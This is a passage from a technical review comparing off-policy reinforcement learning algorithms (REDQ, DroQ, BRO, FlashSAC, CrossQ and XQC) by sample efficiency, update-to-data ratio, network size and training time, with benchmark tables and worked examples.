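Chen and colleagues' Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning (REDQ) addresses the critic's errors. It trains ten critics and makes 20 updates per environment step. For each update, it picks two critics at random and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target for all ten. The policy update uses the average of all ten. If the critics' estimates for an action range from 46 to 55, and the random pair gives 49 and 52, the target uses 49.

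The ensemble size, ten, and the number of critics in the minimum, two, affect the target differently. Chen and colleagues proved, for a simplified version with a finite set of actions and independent errors, that the target's expected bias depends on how many critics enter the minimum, not on the ensemble size. Using only one leads to overestimation, and adding more lowers the estimate. A larger ensemble reduces the random variation in the average. In their experiments on Ant, taking the minimum over a whole ensemble of more than three critics made the estimates far too low and learning unstable.

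On four Gym tasks, REDQ needed between a third and an eighth as many steps as SAC:

| Task and return | SAC, steps | REDQ, steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 3,500 | 933,000 | 116,000 | 8.0 |
| Walker2d, 3,500 | 440,000 | 141,000 | 3.1 |
| Ant, 5,000 | 771,000 | 153,000 | 5.0 |
| Humanoid, 5,000 | 945,000 | 255,000 | 3.7 |

REDQ matched or slightly exceeded MBPO's sample efficiency overall, and MBPO took about 75% longer to run. High sample efficiency on these tasks therefore did not require a learned model. But REDQ makes 200 critic updates per environment step, compared with two for SAC.

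*Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2021) introduced DroQ, an algorithm that reduces that computation by using only two critics while keeping the 20 updates per step. Each critic uses dropout, which randomly switches off some units each time the network runs. The same critic therefore gives slightly different estimates each time, which replaces some of the variety of a large ensemble. DroQ also adds layer normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread so they cannot grow without limit.

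DroQ learned about as fast as REDQ on Walker2d and Ant, faster on Hopper and slightly more slowly on Humanoid. Dropout alone does not explain this success, because a version with a single dropout critic and no layer normalization did much worse on every task except Hopper. On an NVIDIA Tesla K80, an older graphics processor (GPU), one environment step of Humanoid with its updates took 2.4 seconds for REDQ, 0.99 seconds for DroQ and 0.89 seconds for SAC. But Hiraoka and colleagues also ran SAC at a ratio of 20 updates per environment step, so the claim that DroQ is about as computationally efficient as SAC does not apply to SAC at its usual ratio of 1.

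### Periodic resets

REDQ and DroQ limit the critic's errors, while resets address damage already done to the networks. Nikishin and colleagues reinitialized all of SAC's networks every 200,000 steps but kept the replay buffer. Each reset erased the agent's learned behavior, but on the tasks they show, it regained its earlier performance within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well hurt performance badly.

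With 32 updates per step, resets didn't help much on DMC's cheetah-run, where SAC already succeeded reliably. On hopper-hop and humanoid-run, the agent performed better after a reset than it had before. Across all the DMC tasks tested, resets raised SAC's IQM return from 501 to 656, using the best settings for each version, though the 95% intervals overlap slightly (389 to 609 and 549 to 753). The evidence is stronger for DrQ, a related algorithm that learns from camera images. Its IQM rose from 569 to 762, and the intervals don't overlap.

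SR-SAC, introduced by Pierluca D'Oro and colleagues in 2022, combines full resets with a UTD ratio of 32. In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) tested it on 40 tasks from DMC, MyoSuite and MetaWorld, a suite of robot-arm tasks. It scored more than 80% of the maximum on 18 of them. Resets thus make very high UTD ratios usable on some tasks, but at a ratio of 32, a run of one million steps requires 32 million updates. Performance also drops sharply after each reset, which is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot might fall before the policy recovers.

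REDQ and DroQ were developed on Gym, while the original evidence for resets in SAC comes from DMC. Comparing the published scores therefore cannot show which of these remedies works best in general.

### When fewer steps save time

If an agent alternates between acting and learning, its training time is roughly

$$\text{time}=N\times(c_{\text{env}}+\text{UTD}\times c_{\text{update}})$$

where *N* is the number of environment steps the algorithm needs, *c*ₑₙᵥ is the time per step and *c*ᵤₚdₐₜₑ is the time per update. Raising the UTD ratio saves time only if *N* falls enough to make up for the extra updates.

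In an invented example, algorithm A needs 1,000,000 steps at a ratio of 1, and algorithm B needs 300,000 steps at a ratio of 20. Each update takes 2 milliseconds for both.

| Algorithm | Simulator, 0.1 ms per step | Robot, 50 ms per step |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,100 s | 52,000 s |
| B | 12,030 s | 27,000 s |

B is more than three times as sample-efficient in both cases. In the fast simulator, it takes almost six times as long as A because it makes six million updates instead of one million. On the robot, it takes about half as long as A. The two take equal time when 1,000,000 × (*c*ₑₙᵥ + 2) equals 300,000 × (*c*ₑₙᵥ + 40), which gives a break-even point of about 14 milliseconds per step. A faster GPU that cut the update time to 0.5 milliseconds would lower the break-even point to about 3.6 milliseconds.

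The same calculation gives a rough comparison of REDQ and SAC on Gym Humanoid. In Hiraoka and colleagues' timings, a critic update in SAC took about 43 milliseconds, and the environment step and policy update together took another 39, so SAC at a ratio of 1 would take about 82 milliseconds per step. With the step counts from Chen and colleagues, SAC would reach a return of 5,000 in about 21 hours and REDQ in about 170. REDQ needs about a quarter of the steps but would take about eight times as long. On that GPU, each environment step would have to take about 0.8 seconds longer for REDQ to finish first.

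The formula assumes that acting and learning happen one after the other. If a robot keeps moving while a separate computer makes the updates, the slower activity determines the total time. Algorithm B would then need only 15,000 seconds on the robot, since 20 updates fit into each 50-millisecond step. The formula also treats the update time as fixed, although it depends on the size and number of the networks.

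### Larger critics instead of more updates

For years, researchers mostly kept the critic small and looked for ways to update it more often. Simply enlarging it often made results worse. Nauman and colleagues trained more than 15,000 agents to find out when a larger critic helps, and used the results to develop an algorithm called BRO ("Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic").

BRO's critic has about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual number for SAC. It consists of residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input so signals can pass through many layers without fading. Layer normalization follows every main layer. BRO also uses weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, and periodically resets all its parameters.

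BRO is "optimistic" in that it averages its two critics' values, whereas SAC uses the lower one. Nauman and colleagues found that BRO's other safeguards controlled overestimation and that using the lower value only slowed learning. BRO's critics also predict a range of possible returns instead of a single average, and a second policy explores actions whose value might be high. The standard version makes 10 updates per step, and BRO (Fast) makes two.

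To compare the effects of larger critics and more frequent updates, Nauman and colleagues trained BRO with five critic sizes, from 0.55 to 26 million parameters, and five UTD ratios, from 1 to 15. The main comparison covered ten tasks from DMC and MetaWorld, with ten seeds for each combination. They averaged performance over four points in training, so agents that learned early scored higher. Both changes helped, but critic size had the larger effect, up to about 5 million parameters. The largest critic at a ratio of 1 clearly beat a small one at a ratio of 15 and took a third of the time.

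The time difference comes from the order in which a computer must do the work. Each gradient update starts from the weights that the previous update produced, so updates must run one after another. Because the units within a layer do not depend on one another, a GPU can calculate thousands of them at once. A small network leaves much of the GPU idle, so widening it adds little time until the GPU is full. Extra layers add more time because each layer needs the output of the one before it.

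BRO's largest critic at a replay ratio of 5 took about as long to train as its smallest at a replay ratio of 15, even though it did roughly 16 times as much arithmetic, as estimated by multiplying parameters by updates. The larger critic can do this extra work in the same time only if the GPU has spare capacity. Nauman and colleagues note that larger networks also need more memory and may respond too slowly for robots that must act many times a second.

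A larger critic does not help every algorithm. With the same network, the best version of ordinary SAC reached only about 25% of the maximum score, compared with over 90% for BRO. The gain therefore depends on combining size with network design, resets and optimism.

On the full set of 40 tasks, BRO (Fast) and TD-MPC2 were about equal when plotted against steps, but BRO (Fast) was well ahead when plotted against time. This is because even standard BRO, with its 10 updates per step, ran about 25% faster than TD-MPC2, and BRO (Fast) ran about as fast as SAC.

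### Dividing a computing budget

BRO's experiments left open how to divide a fixed amount of computing between size and updates. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, studied this with BRO and SimbaV2, another SAC-based algorithm designed for large networks. They count computing in arithmetic operations, which are proportional to the UTD ratio *U* times the number of parameters *P* times the number of environment steps *N*. They then fitted a formula for how many steps an algorithm needs to reach a given return:

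$$N(U,P)\approx N_{\min}+\left(\frac{a}{U}\right)^{\alpha}+\left(\frac{b}{P}\right)^{\beta}$$

*N*ₘᵢₙ is the minimum number of steps, which extra computation cannot reduce. The other two terms are the additional steps the agent needs because it makes too few updates or its network is too small. The constants *a*, *b*, α and β depend on the task and the target return.

Because the terms add up, reducing only one soon stops helping. In an invented example, each of the two terms is 200,000 steps, the minimum is 100,000 and both exponents are 1, so the agent needs 500,000 steps. Quadrupling either the UTD ratio or the network size alone reduces this to 350,000. Doubling both uses the same computation per step as quadrupling one, but reduces the total to 300,000.

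For the same computing budget, raising only the update-to-data (UTD) ratio required 26% more data on average than the recommended mix, and raising only the network size required 11% more. Fu and colleagues suggest enlarging the network and raising the UTD ratio mildly as a starting point. Their formula predicted the data needed for larger, previously untested combinations with an average error of 18%. But the best mix varied between tasks, and all the tasks came from DMC and HumanoidBench, a suite built around a simulated humanoid robot, so the formula's constants may not apply to Gym or MyoSuite.

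The study also found a reason why small critics perform poorly under heavy training. Fu and colleagues measured the gap between the critic's estimates and its targets, both on training data and on held-out transitions. Larger batches reduced the gap on the training data for critics of every size, but for small critics they often increased it on the held-out data. A small network has to use the same features for many different situations, so fitting some values more precisely distorts others, and those distorted values then enter the next targets.

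To test this explanation, the researchers trained an extra network to copy the main critic's targets without influencing the agent. When a small main critic supplied the targets, even a large extra network had high errors on held-out data. When a large main critic supplied them, smaller extra networks did fairly well. Target quality therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network learning from the targets. This supports using larger batches with larger critics and smaller batches with higher UTD ratios.

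The combination of network size and number of updates that needs the least arithmetic may not be the fastest to run. Fu and colleagues count doubling the parameters as the same increase in computation as doubling the updates. On a GPU with spare capacity, doubling the parameters takes less time, so anyone short of time rather than computation would choose a larger network and fewer updates.

### Thousands of simulators

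The algorithms above mostly learn from one simulator at a time. Newer simulators can run thousands of copies of a task on one GPU, producing new data so quickly that repeated updates on old data are often a poor use of time. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts SAC to these conditions. It collects data from 1,024 simulators and makes only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions, a UTD ratio of about 0.002. To learn enough from so few updates, it uses batches of 2,048 transitions, a buffer of up to 10 million transitions and networks of 2.5 million parameters.

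For ordinary tasks with a single simulator, FlashSAC uses a ratio of 1 and batches of 512. Multiplying the ratio by the batch size gives the average number of times each algorithm draws a transition during training:

| Algorithm | Updates per step | Batch size | Average draws per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1 | 256 | 256 |
| REDQ | 20 | 256 | 5,120 |
| SR-SAC | 32 | 256 | 8,192 |
| BRO | 10 | 128 | 1,280 |
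| BRO (Fast) | 2 | 128 | 256 |
| FlashSAC, one simulator | 1 | 512 | 512 |
| FlashSAC, 1,024 simulators | 0.002 | 2,048 | 4 |

FlashSAC stays stable by limiting the size of its weights, internal signals and gradients. After every update, it rescales each weight vector to a length of one. It also uses a form of batch normalization borrowed from CrossQ. Finally, it divides rewards by a running estimate of their scale, which addresses the difference in reward scale between Gym and DMC.

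Kim and colleagues used parallel simulators to compare FlashSAC with PPO on 25 tasks. PPO ran for 200 million steps and FlashSAC for 50 million, and PPO used about three times as much compute. FlashSAC was only slightly better on tasks with simple grippers and four-legged robots, but it achieved much higher returns in less time on tasks with dexterous hands and humanoids. It also trained a walking policy for a real Unitree G1 humanoid in about 20 minutes of simulation, compared with about three hours for PPO.

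Kim and colleagues also varied the UTD ratio and plotted the results against time. Agents learned faster at lower ratios, the opposite of what one would expect from REDQ's curves, which are plotted against steps. The cost model explains the difference, because when a thousand simulators supply data very quickly, using fewer steps saves little time, and every update delays the next round of data.

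FlashSAC was tested with a single simulator on 40 tasks from Gym, DMC, MyoSuite and HumanoidBench, and it outperformed methods designed for sample efficiency on the representative tasks shown. It used nearly the same settings throughout, with small adjustments for each suite's conventions. PPO, the on-policy method, did particularly poorly in these tests. Update-heavy training is therefore no longer the only way to get good sample efficiency, even when data are scarce.

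*WarpSAC* (Wu, Tang et al., 2026) tested whether FlashSAC's safeguards are equally useful with one simulator and with many. The study separately varied how the agent samples from the buffer, whether it rescales its network weights after each update, and whether it uses one critic or two. Its sampling method favors recent transitions by lowering each transition's sampling weight linearly with age, from 1 to a minimum of 0.1. This offsets uniform sampling's tendency to draw early transitions most often, and it helped with one simulator and with many.

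The value of the other safeguards differed between the two settings. With one simulator, rescaling the weights usually helped, though the agent did slightly better without it on Gym Humanoid. With many simulators, rescaling often hurt learning, especially in small networks. This may be because tight limits keep a critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions from being wildly wrong, and varied data leave fewer actions unfamiliar. Using a single critic gave the best results on a robot-arm suite but less consistent results on a humanoid walking over rough ground.

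Wu and colleagues combined these findings into two versions of WarpSAC and compared them with FlashSAC by the area under the learning curve, which increases with faster learning and higher final scores. The average gain was 4.5% over nine environments with one simulator and 23.1% over fourteen environments with many simulators, which together make up 23 of the 67 tasks in the study. The two groups also differed in their tasks, batch sizes, buffer sizes and updates per step, so the results do not show that the number of simulators alone determines which version does best.

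### What a time axis measures

Elapsed time depends on how the algorithm is programmed as well as on the hardware. Wu and colleagues timed a full FlashSAC update on one NVIDIA RTX 5060 Ti GPU. The original PyTorch code took 13.9 milliseconds with mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic with shorter, less exact numbers. Their own version used the same learning rule but was written in JAX, a different framework, and used a 16-bit number format. It took 7.9 milliseconds, which is 1.76 times as fast.

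Even the effect of a single setting can vary. Kim and colleagues report that mixed precision cut their training time by 5 to 10%. In Wu and colleagues' test of the PyTorch code, turning mixed precision off made the full update faster, at 12.3 milliseconds. Both results can be correct, because the tests used different GPUs and Kim and colleagues timed whole training runs, while Wu and colleagues timed only updates.

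A faster update may also make little difference to the whole run. On four tasks with parallel simulators, Wu and colleagues found that a WarpSAC variant finished 1.03 to 1.11 times as fast as FlashSAC. Updates take up little of the time at such a low UTD ratio. If they account for 11% of a run, making them 1.76 times as fast shortens the run by about 5%. The same speedup could nearly halve the training time of an algorithm with 20 updates per step.

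Comparisons also depend on how much effort goes into the baseline. For their tests on a real humanoid, Wu and colleagues added mixed precision and compiled code to PPO because the standard version would have been needlessly slow. On the same type of GPU, WarpSAC reached the target performance in about 35 minutes and FlashSAC in about 55.

Some published time curves lack measured times for some methods. In three of the four suites with parallel simulators, FlashSAC's records lacked complete timings, so Wu and colleagues plotted its scores against the elapsed time of a similar WarpSAC run. They disclose this and argue that the two run at nearly the same speed. But WarpSAC's reported 19.1% advantage over time on MuJoCo Playground, a suite of humanoid tasks for parallel simulators, depends on the assumption that their speeds are that close.

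## CrossQ: fast and sample-efficient on Gym locomotion, unreliable on other suites

CrossQ (Bhatt, Palenicek et al., 2024) saves computation by making fewer updates, rather than by running each update faster. It matched or exceeded the sample efficiency of REDQ and DroQ with one update per environment step instead of 20. The name refers to what the algorithm crosses out, mainly SAC's target network. But the original benchmark results all came from Gym. When some of the same researchers later ran CrossQ on DMC and MyoSuite, it needed retuning and still failed to learn some tasks.

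### Two batches with different statistics

CrossQ makes three main changes to SAC. It adds batch normalization to the critic, removes the target network, and widens the critic's hidden layers from 256 to 2,048 units. Batch normalization rescales each unit's output by comparing it with the same unit's outputs for the rest of the batch:

$$\hat h = g\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

Here *h* is the unit's output for one example, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its outputs over the batch, and *g* and *b* are learned numbers. This normalization keeps signals in a similar range throughout training, which usually helps deep networks learn faster. The network also stores running averages of μ and σ, which can later replace the current batch's statistics.

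Batch normalization had long been standard in image recognition, but Hiraoka and colleagues found that it made critics fail to train, so they used layer normalization in DroQ instead. Bhatt and colleagues traced the failure to a mismatch between the two kinds of input in SAC's critic loss. The critic evaluates replayed pairs (*s*, *a*), whose actions came from older policies, while the target network evaluates pairs (*s′*, *a′*), whose actions come from the current policy. The target network's running averages for batch normalization come from the critic, which computed them only on replayed actions, so they don't match the target network's inputs.

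Suppose a unit's output equals the torque on the hopper's knee. Replayed torques have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but the current policy has learned to push hard, so its torques average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Normalizing with the stored statistics turns the new torques into values around 1.6, nearly all between 1.2 and 2.0. The later layers learned from inputs centered on zero, and the whole batch now lies in a range that was rare in their training, so the estimates that go into the targets are unreliable.

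CrossQ avoids this by evaluating both kinds of input together:

1. It draws 256 stored transitions and samples a new action *a′* from the current policy at each next state.
2. It stacks the 256 replayed pairs (*s*, *a*) and the 256 new pairs (*s′*, *a′*) into one batch of 512.
3. It passes this batch through both critics once. Every normalization layer computes μ and σ from all 512 examples.
4. It splits the outputs in half again. The values of the new pairs give the targets, using the lower of the two critics' estimates and the entropy bonus, as in SAC.
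5. It updates the critics to bring the values of the replayed pairs closer to the targets, treating the targets as fixed numbers.

In the torque example, the combined batch has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.54. After normalization, replayed torques average −0.74 and new ones +0.74, so both groups stay in range. Normalizing each half separately would also keep them in range, but it would move both averages to zero. The next layer would then receive the same value for a torque of 0.8 from the current policy as for a replayed torque of 0, although the two have different consequences.

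### Training without a target network

The joint pass uses one set of weights for both halves of the batch, so it doesn't need a separate target network. Removing the target network from ordinary SAC, however, can make the critic diverge. An update that raises the value of one state often raises the value of the next state too, because the two states are similar inputs to the network. That raises the target, so the following update raises the first value again. SAC's target network is a slowly changing copy of the critic, which delays this feedback but also slows learning.

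Bhatt and colleagues found that limiting the signals inside the critic also prevented divergence. In a small experiment, they removed the target network from SAC and tried different activation functions, which determine how each unit responds to its input. Training was highly unstable in most environments with functions that have no upper limit, including the usual ReLU. It did not diverge with bounded functions such as tanh, or with ReLU followed by a normalizing step. Layer normalization also worked, so batch normalization is not the only way to train without a target network. The researchers present this as an empirical observation and offer no theory of why it holds.

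A second experiment separated the effects of the two changes. It used tanh in every critic so that SAC could run without a target network, and averaged ten seeds per task. Removing the target network alone improved performance only slightly. With batch normalization and the target network still in place, the agent learned nothing in half of the environments. Adding batch normalization and removing the target network together gave the best overall result by a wide margin. Most of CrossQ's gain therefore comes from batch normalization, once the critic no longer relies on mismatched statistics.

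### Results on six Gym tasks

Bhatt and colleagues compared CrossQ with SAC, REDQ and DroQ on six Gym tasks, with ten seeds each. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the learning curves of CrossQ and REDQ overlapped. On Ant, REDQ learned faster at first, but CrossQ caught up. CrossQ was substantially better than all three other methods on Humanoid and on HumanoidStandup, where the robot must get up from the ground. It used 300,000 critic updates, compared with 6 million for REDQ and DroQ.

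The researchers also timed training on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 GPU, averaging over four seeds. The times cover 120,000 environment steps for Hopper and 300,000 for the other tasks:

| Task | SAC, minutes | CrossQ, minutes | REDQ, minutes | DroQ, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5.4 | 8.5 | 21.9 | 23.8 |
| Walker2d | 17.6 | 22.3 | 58.4 | 70.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 14.1 | 21.1 | 52.7 | 65.7 |
| Ant | 15.4 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 69.7 |
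| Humanoid | 26.8 | 34.7 | 138.3 | 137.6 |
| HumanoidStandup | 24.7 | 31.9 | 141.4 | 131.5 |

CrossQ was roughly four times as fast as REDQ and DroQ on the two humanoid tasks, which matches Bhatt and colleagues' description, but only 2.5 to 3.2 times as fast on the other four. It took 27 to 56% longer than SAC, mainly because of its wider critic. A version whose critic had the usual 256 units ran about as fast as SAC and remained competitive with full CrossQ on four of the six tasks. DroQ was no faster than REDQ on most tasks in these timings, although it took less than half as long in Hiraoka and colleagues' timings on an older GPU.

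CrossQ has other settings that differ from SAC's defaults, which Bhatt and colleagues chose through a series of grid searches. It updates the policy once for every three critic updates. It also sets momentum in the Adam optimizer to 0.5 instead of 0.9, so past gradients have less influence on each step. Restoring momentum to 0.9 hurt performance in some environments. Updating the policy after every critic update made little difference except on Ant. Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization slowed learning, and removing normalization made training diverge.

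These results also suggest that a critic may not need very accurate value estimates to be sample-efficient. REDQ generally had the lowest estimation bias, yet CrossQ learned as fast or faster. In some environments CrossQ's bias was higher than DroQ's.

CrossQ showed some signs of instability even on Gym. On Humanoid, two runs never learned and their value estimates exploded, so the strong average on that task includes two complete failures. In Weights & Biases' *CrossQ- SBX Perf Report*, a separate set of runs with three seeds, CrossQ was inconsistent on Swimmer, a Gym task that the original experiments left out. It also did worse than TQC, another descendant of SAC, on a difficult two-legged walking task outside the MuJoCo group.

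### Three tasks with three different patterns

Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, tested CrossQ on 15 DMC tasks and 10 MyoSuite tasks, using ten seeds per task and training for a million steps. They had hoped that more updates per step would improve CrossQ further, but they found it "brittle to tune" on both suites, even at a UTD ratio of 1. At that ratio, it learned slowly on most tasks and never found a good policy on some. A misunderstanding of the algorithm is unlikely to explain these failures, because Palenicek and Peters had helped to create CrossQ and the team followed the original code.

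They tested CrossQ with different settings from those that had succeeded on Gym. After searching over learning rates and network widths, they chose a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.001 and critic layers of 512 units instead of 2,048. They also used Adam's usual momentum of 0.9. Simply reusing the Gym settings therefore can't explain the poor results, but a combination outside the search might have worked better.

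The team looked closely at three DMC tasks, comparing CrossQ at UTD ratios of 1 and 5 with SAC at its standard settings:

- On dog-stand, where a simulated dog must stand up, CrossQ trained stably with one update per step. With five, it became unstable and scored lower.
- On dog-trot, the extra updates made almost no difference.
- On humanoid-walk, five updates were better than one, but they only brought CrossQ level with SAC.

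The confidence intervals were very wide for all the CrossQ runs, so the same settings could succeed with one seed and fail with another.

Palenicek and colleagues first examined the critic's value estimates, which Chen and colleagues had blamed for SAC's failures at high UTD ratios. They measured the errors using Chen and colleagues' method, taking the first 350 states and actions from each of five episodes. They divided the errors by the actual discounted returns and focused on the standard deviation of the results.

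This spread fluctuated strongly for SAC and both versions of CrossQ, whether or not they learned well. On dog-stand, CrossQ with five updates had a small spread but still learned unreliably. The researchers concluded that something else caused the instability.

They were less sure of this in Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization*, a short paper limited to the DMC tasks, where they linked CrossQ's poor performance to large and fluctuating value errors. The two accounts can both be true if errors explode in only some failed runs, but then exploding errors are at most part of the explanation. The dog-stand result is more informative because CrossQ failed there even though its value errors did not explode.

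The size of the critic's weights was a better match. The team summed the norms of the weight vectors in the critic's three main layers (a norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights). This total grew during training for every agent, and fastest for CrossQ at the higher UTD ratio. That fits the general finding that CrossQ gained little from extra updates. But weight growth does not predict which tasks will suffer, because faster growth came with lower returns on dog-stand, similar returns on dog-trot and higher returns on humanoid-walk.

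In the May revision of their longer paper, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025) added measurements showing that more updates led to more dead neurons (units that no longer respond to any input), as well as larger weights, on the dog and humanoid tasks and the hard MyoSuite tasks. Overall performance stayed about the same. They also mention that CrossQ taught a real four-legged robot to walk in every direction from eight minutes of experience, so it can work outside Gym despite its weaknesses on DMC and MyoSuite.

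### How growing weights slow learning

Large weights slow learning because batch normalization cancels their effect on the output but not their effect on the gradient. Suppose that all of a layer's weights *w*, along with its constant terms, are multiplied by a positive number *c*. Every output *h* becomes *c* times as large, and so do the batch mean μ and the standard deviation σ. The normalized output is then

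$$g\,\frac{c h-c\mu}{c\sigma}+b=g\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

The factor *c* has disappeared. CrossQ applies ReLU before it normalizes, but this doesn't affect the result, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it passes on any positive factor. If *f* is the critic's output as a function of the weights in this layer, then *f*(*cw*) = *f*(*w*). Differentiating both sides with respect to *w* gives the gradient:

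$$c\,\nabla f(cw)=\nabla f(w)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla f(cw)=\frac{1}{c}\,\nabla f(w)$$

Weights that are ten times as long therefore have a gradient one tenth the size. The length of *w* doesn't affect the critic's output, so only a change in its direction can. The effective learning rate measures how far an update turns the weights relative to their length.

Suppose a weight vector of length 1 receives a step of 0.01, or 1% of its length. If the vector grows to length 10, plain gradient descent takes a step of only 0.001, or 0.01% of the length. Adam largely compensates for the smaller gradients, so its step stays near 0.01, or 0.1% of the length. The critic therefore learns about a tenth as fast with Adam and about a hundredth as fast with plain gradient descent, even though the learning rate setting is unchanged.

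The same property helps explain why the weights grow. Moving *w* along its own direction doesn't change the output, so the gradient has no component in that direction and must be perpendicular to *w*. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step at right angles always makes the vector longer:

$$\lVert w-\eta\nabla L\rVert^2=\lVert w\rVert^2+\eta^2\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$$

Here *L* is the loss, η is the learning rate and the double bars denote length. This is only approximate with Adam, because Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately. But it suggests why the weights would grow faster with five updates per environment step than with one, and why the effective learning rate would fall sooner over the same number of environment steps.

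Many researchers lower the learning rate on purpose late in training, and a falling rate is not harmful in itself. But in reinforcement learning, the critic's targets keep changing as the policy improves and reaches new states, and a critic that has already slowed down can't keep up. This is a form of loss of plasticity, and it would do more damage on a task that takes a long time to learn. That may be one reason CrossQ has more trouble with DMC's dogs and humanoids than with Gym's simpler bodies. However, Palenicek and colleagues ran these experiments only on DMC and MyoSuite and did not show that CrossQ's weights grow less on Gym. Their mechanism explains how CrossQ can fail, but they haven't shown that it accounts for the difference between suites.

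### Weight normalization and the return of the target network

To stop growing weights from lowering the effective learning rate, Palenicek and colleagues rescale the weights of the critic's first two layers to a length of one after every update. This doesn't change the critic's output because batch normalization follows each of these layers. The last layer has no normalization after it, so rescaling its weights would change the critic's values. They use weight decay there instead, as BRO does.

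They also brought back the target network that CrossQ had removed. To avoid the original mismatch, they pass the joint batch of replayed and new actions through both the critic and the target network, its slowly updated copy, and each network computes its statistics from that batch. This version's success suggests that target networks and batch normalization are compatible, and that the earlier experiment probably failed because it used stored statistics.

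In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, the team compared the improved CrossQ at a UTD ratio of 5 with BRO at 10. CrossQ with weight normalization was competitive with BRO on both suites, including the dog and humanoid tasks. It had about 600,000 parameters to BRO's 5 million, and it needed neither resets nor a second policy for exploration. On DMC, its learning curves improved with each increase in the UTD ratio, from 1 to 2 to 5.

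CrossQ had half BRO's UTD ratio but twice its batch size (256 transitions instead of 128), so both drew each transition about 1,280 times on average. They also differed in action repeat, the number of simulator steps for which the agent holds each action, which was two for CrossQ and one for BRO. BRO's scores came from its own developers.

The revised version compares CrossQ, BRO and SimBa more evenly, using a UTD ratio of 2 for all three. The improved CrossQ outperformed the other two on the combined results, and it kept its lead when the team plotted performance against training speed on a single RTX 4090 GPU. Across all the ratios tested, it "nearly always" beat both at equal ratios. BRO still used smaller batches than CrossQ, so at a ratio of 2, CrossQ drew each transition 512 times, while BRO drew each one 256 times.

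| | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | CrossQ with weight normalization at UTD 5, BRO at UTD 10 | CrossQ with weight normalization, BRO and SimBa, all at UTD 2 |
| Result | Competitive with BRO | Better than BRO and SimBa |
| Elapsed time | Not compared | Compared on one RTX 4090 |
| Confidence intervals | 95% | 90% |
| Removing the target network | Large drop on DMC, no significant difference on MyoSuite | Large drop on DMC, small but significant difference on MyoSuite |

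The best evidence that weight normalization caused much of the improvement comes from experiments that change one component at a time. Removing it from the improved algorithm hurt performance more than any other change, and on MyoSuite the agent often learned nothing useful without it. Removing the target network hurt performance almost as much on DMC. The original claim that batch normalization makes target networks unnecessary therefore held on the Gym tasks but not on this broader set.

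Palenicek and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights instead of fixing their lengths. The penalty did worse at every strength tested, perhaps because each task needs a different strength. Adding periodic resets to the improved CrossQ helped slightly on the seven dog and humanoid tasks and made no difference on the other 18. This suggests that loss of plasticity was no longer a major problem, since resets should have helped more if it were.

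These experiments do not prove that weight normalization works because of the effective learning rate. Fixing the weights' length raises the effective learning rate late in training, but it could also help in other ways, such as by changing how the layers learn relative to one another. A more direct test would let the weights grow and raise the learning rate to compensate. If that worked as well as weight normalization, the effective learning rate would be the likely cause. The researchers note that their theory describes how the network behaves and does not predict sample efficiency.

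Weight normalization also left some tasks unsolved. In Palenicek and colleagues' short paper, CrossQ with weight normalization and a UTD ratio of 10 matched BRO on most DMC tasks, but not on hopper-hop or pendulum-swingup. They attribute the pendulum result to its sparse reward, which an agent earns only after swinging the pendulum up. Hopper-hop poses a similar problem because an agent on the ground earns nothing. Weight normalization helps the critic keep learning, but this is little help if the agent rarely finds any reward.

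### XQC: one design for four suites

Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025) designed the critic in *XQC* to work across suites without retuning. XQC keeps batch normalization, weight normalization and the target network, makes two updates per step, and has four hidden layers of 512 units. Its main addition is a cross-entropy loss. The critic assigns probabilities to 101 possible values instead of predicting a single value, and the loss measures how far these probabilities are from the target probabilities. XQC also divides rewards by a running estimate of the spread of returns, so that values from any suite fit the same range.

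The new loss limits the effect of bad targets. With a squared error, the gradient at the critic's output is proportional to the error, so an error of 50 produces a gradient 50 times as large as an error of 1. With cross-entropy, that gradient can never exceed √2, however large the error. Fixed weights and bounded gradients together keep the effective learning rate nearly constant.

Palenicek and colleagues chose these components by measuring the condition number of the critic's loss, which is the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. Gradient descent is slow when this ratio is high. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A learning rate of 0.01 removes all the error in the first direction in one step, but only 1% per step in the second, so halving the error there takes about 69 steps. A learning rate above 0.02 would shrink the error in the second direction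 faster but make the error in the first diverge.

The team trained 12 kinds of critic on dog-trot, with five seeds each, covering every combination of batch, layer or no normalization, with or without weight normalization, and one of two losses. Lower condition numbers tended to accompany higher returns, and the combination used in XQC had both the lowest condition numbers and the best performance. This is a correlation on one task, and the three components change many things at once, any of which could improve both the curvature and the return. The accompanying proof that cross-entropy keeps the condition number bounded requires strong weight decay, which XQC does not use in practice.

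The benchmark results cover 70 tasks. In 55 of them, the agent receives joint positions and similar measurements: 25 from DMC, 14 from HumanoidBench, 10 from MyoSuite and 6 from Gym. XQC used the same network, learning rate and UTD ratio on all 55. A few other settings varied by fixed rules. For example, the action repeat was one on Gym and two elsewhere, and the discount factor depended on episode length. "One setting" applies only to these 55 tasks, because XQC used the settings of DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ, on the other 15, which are DMC tasks seen through a camera.

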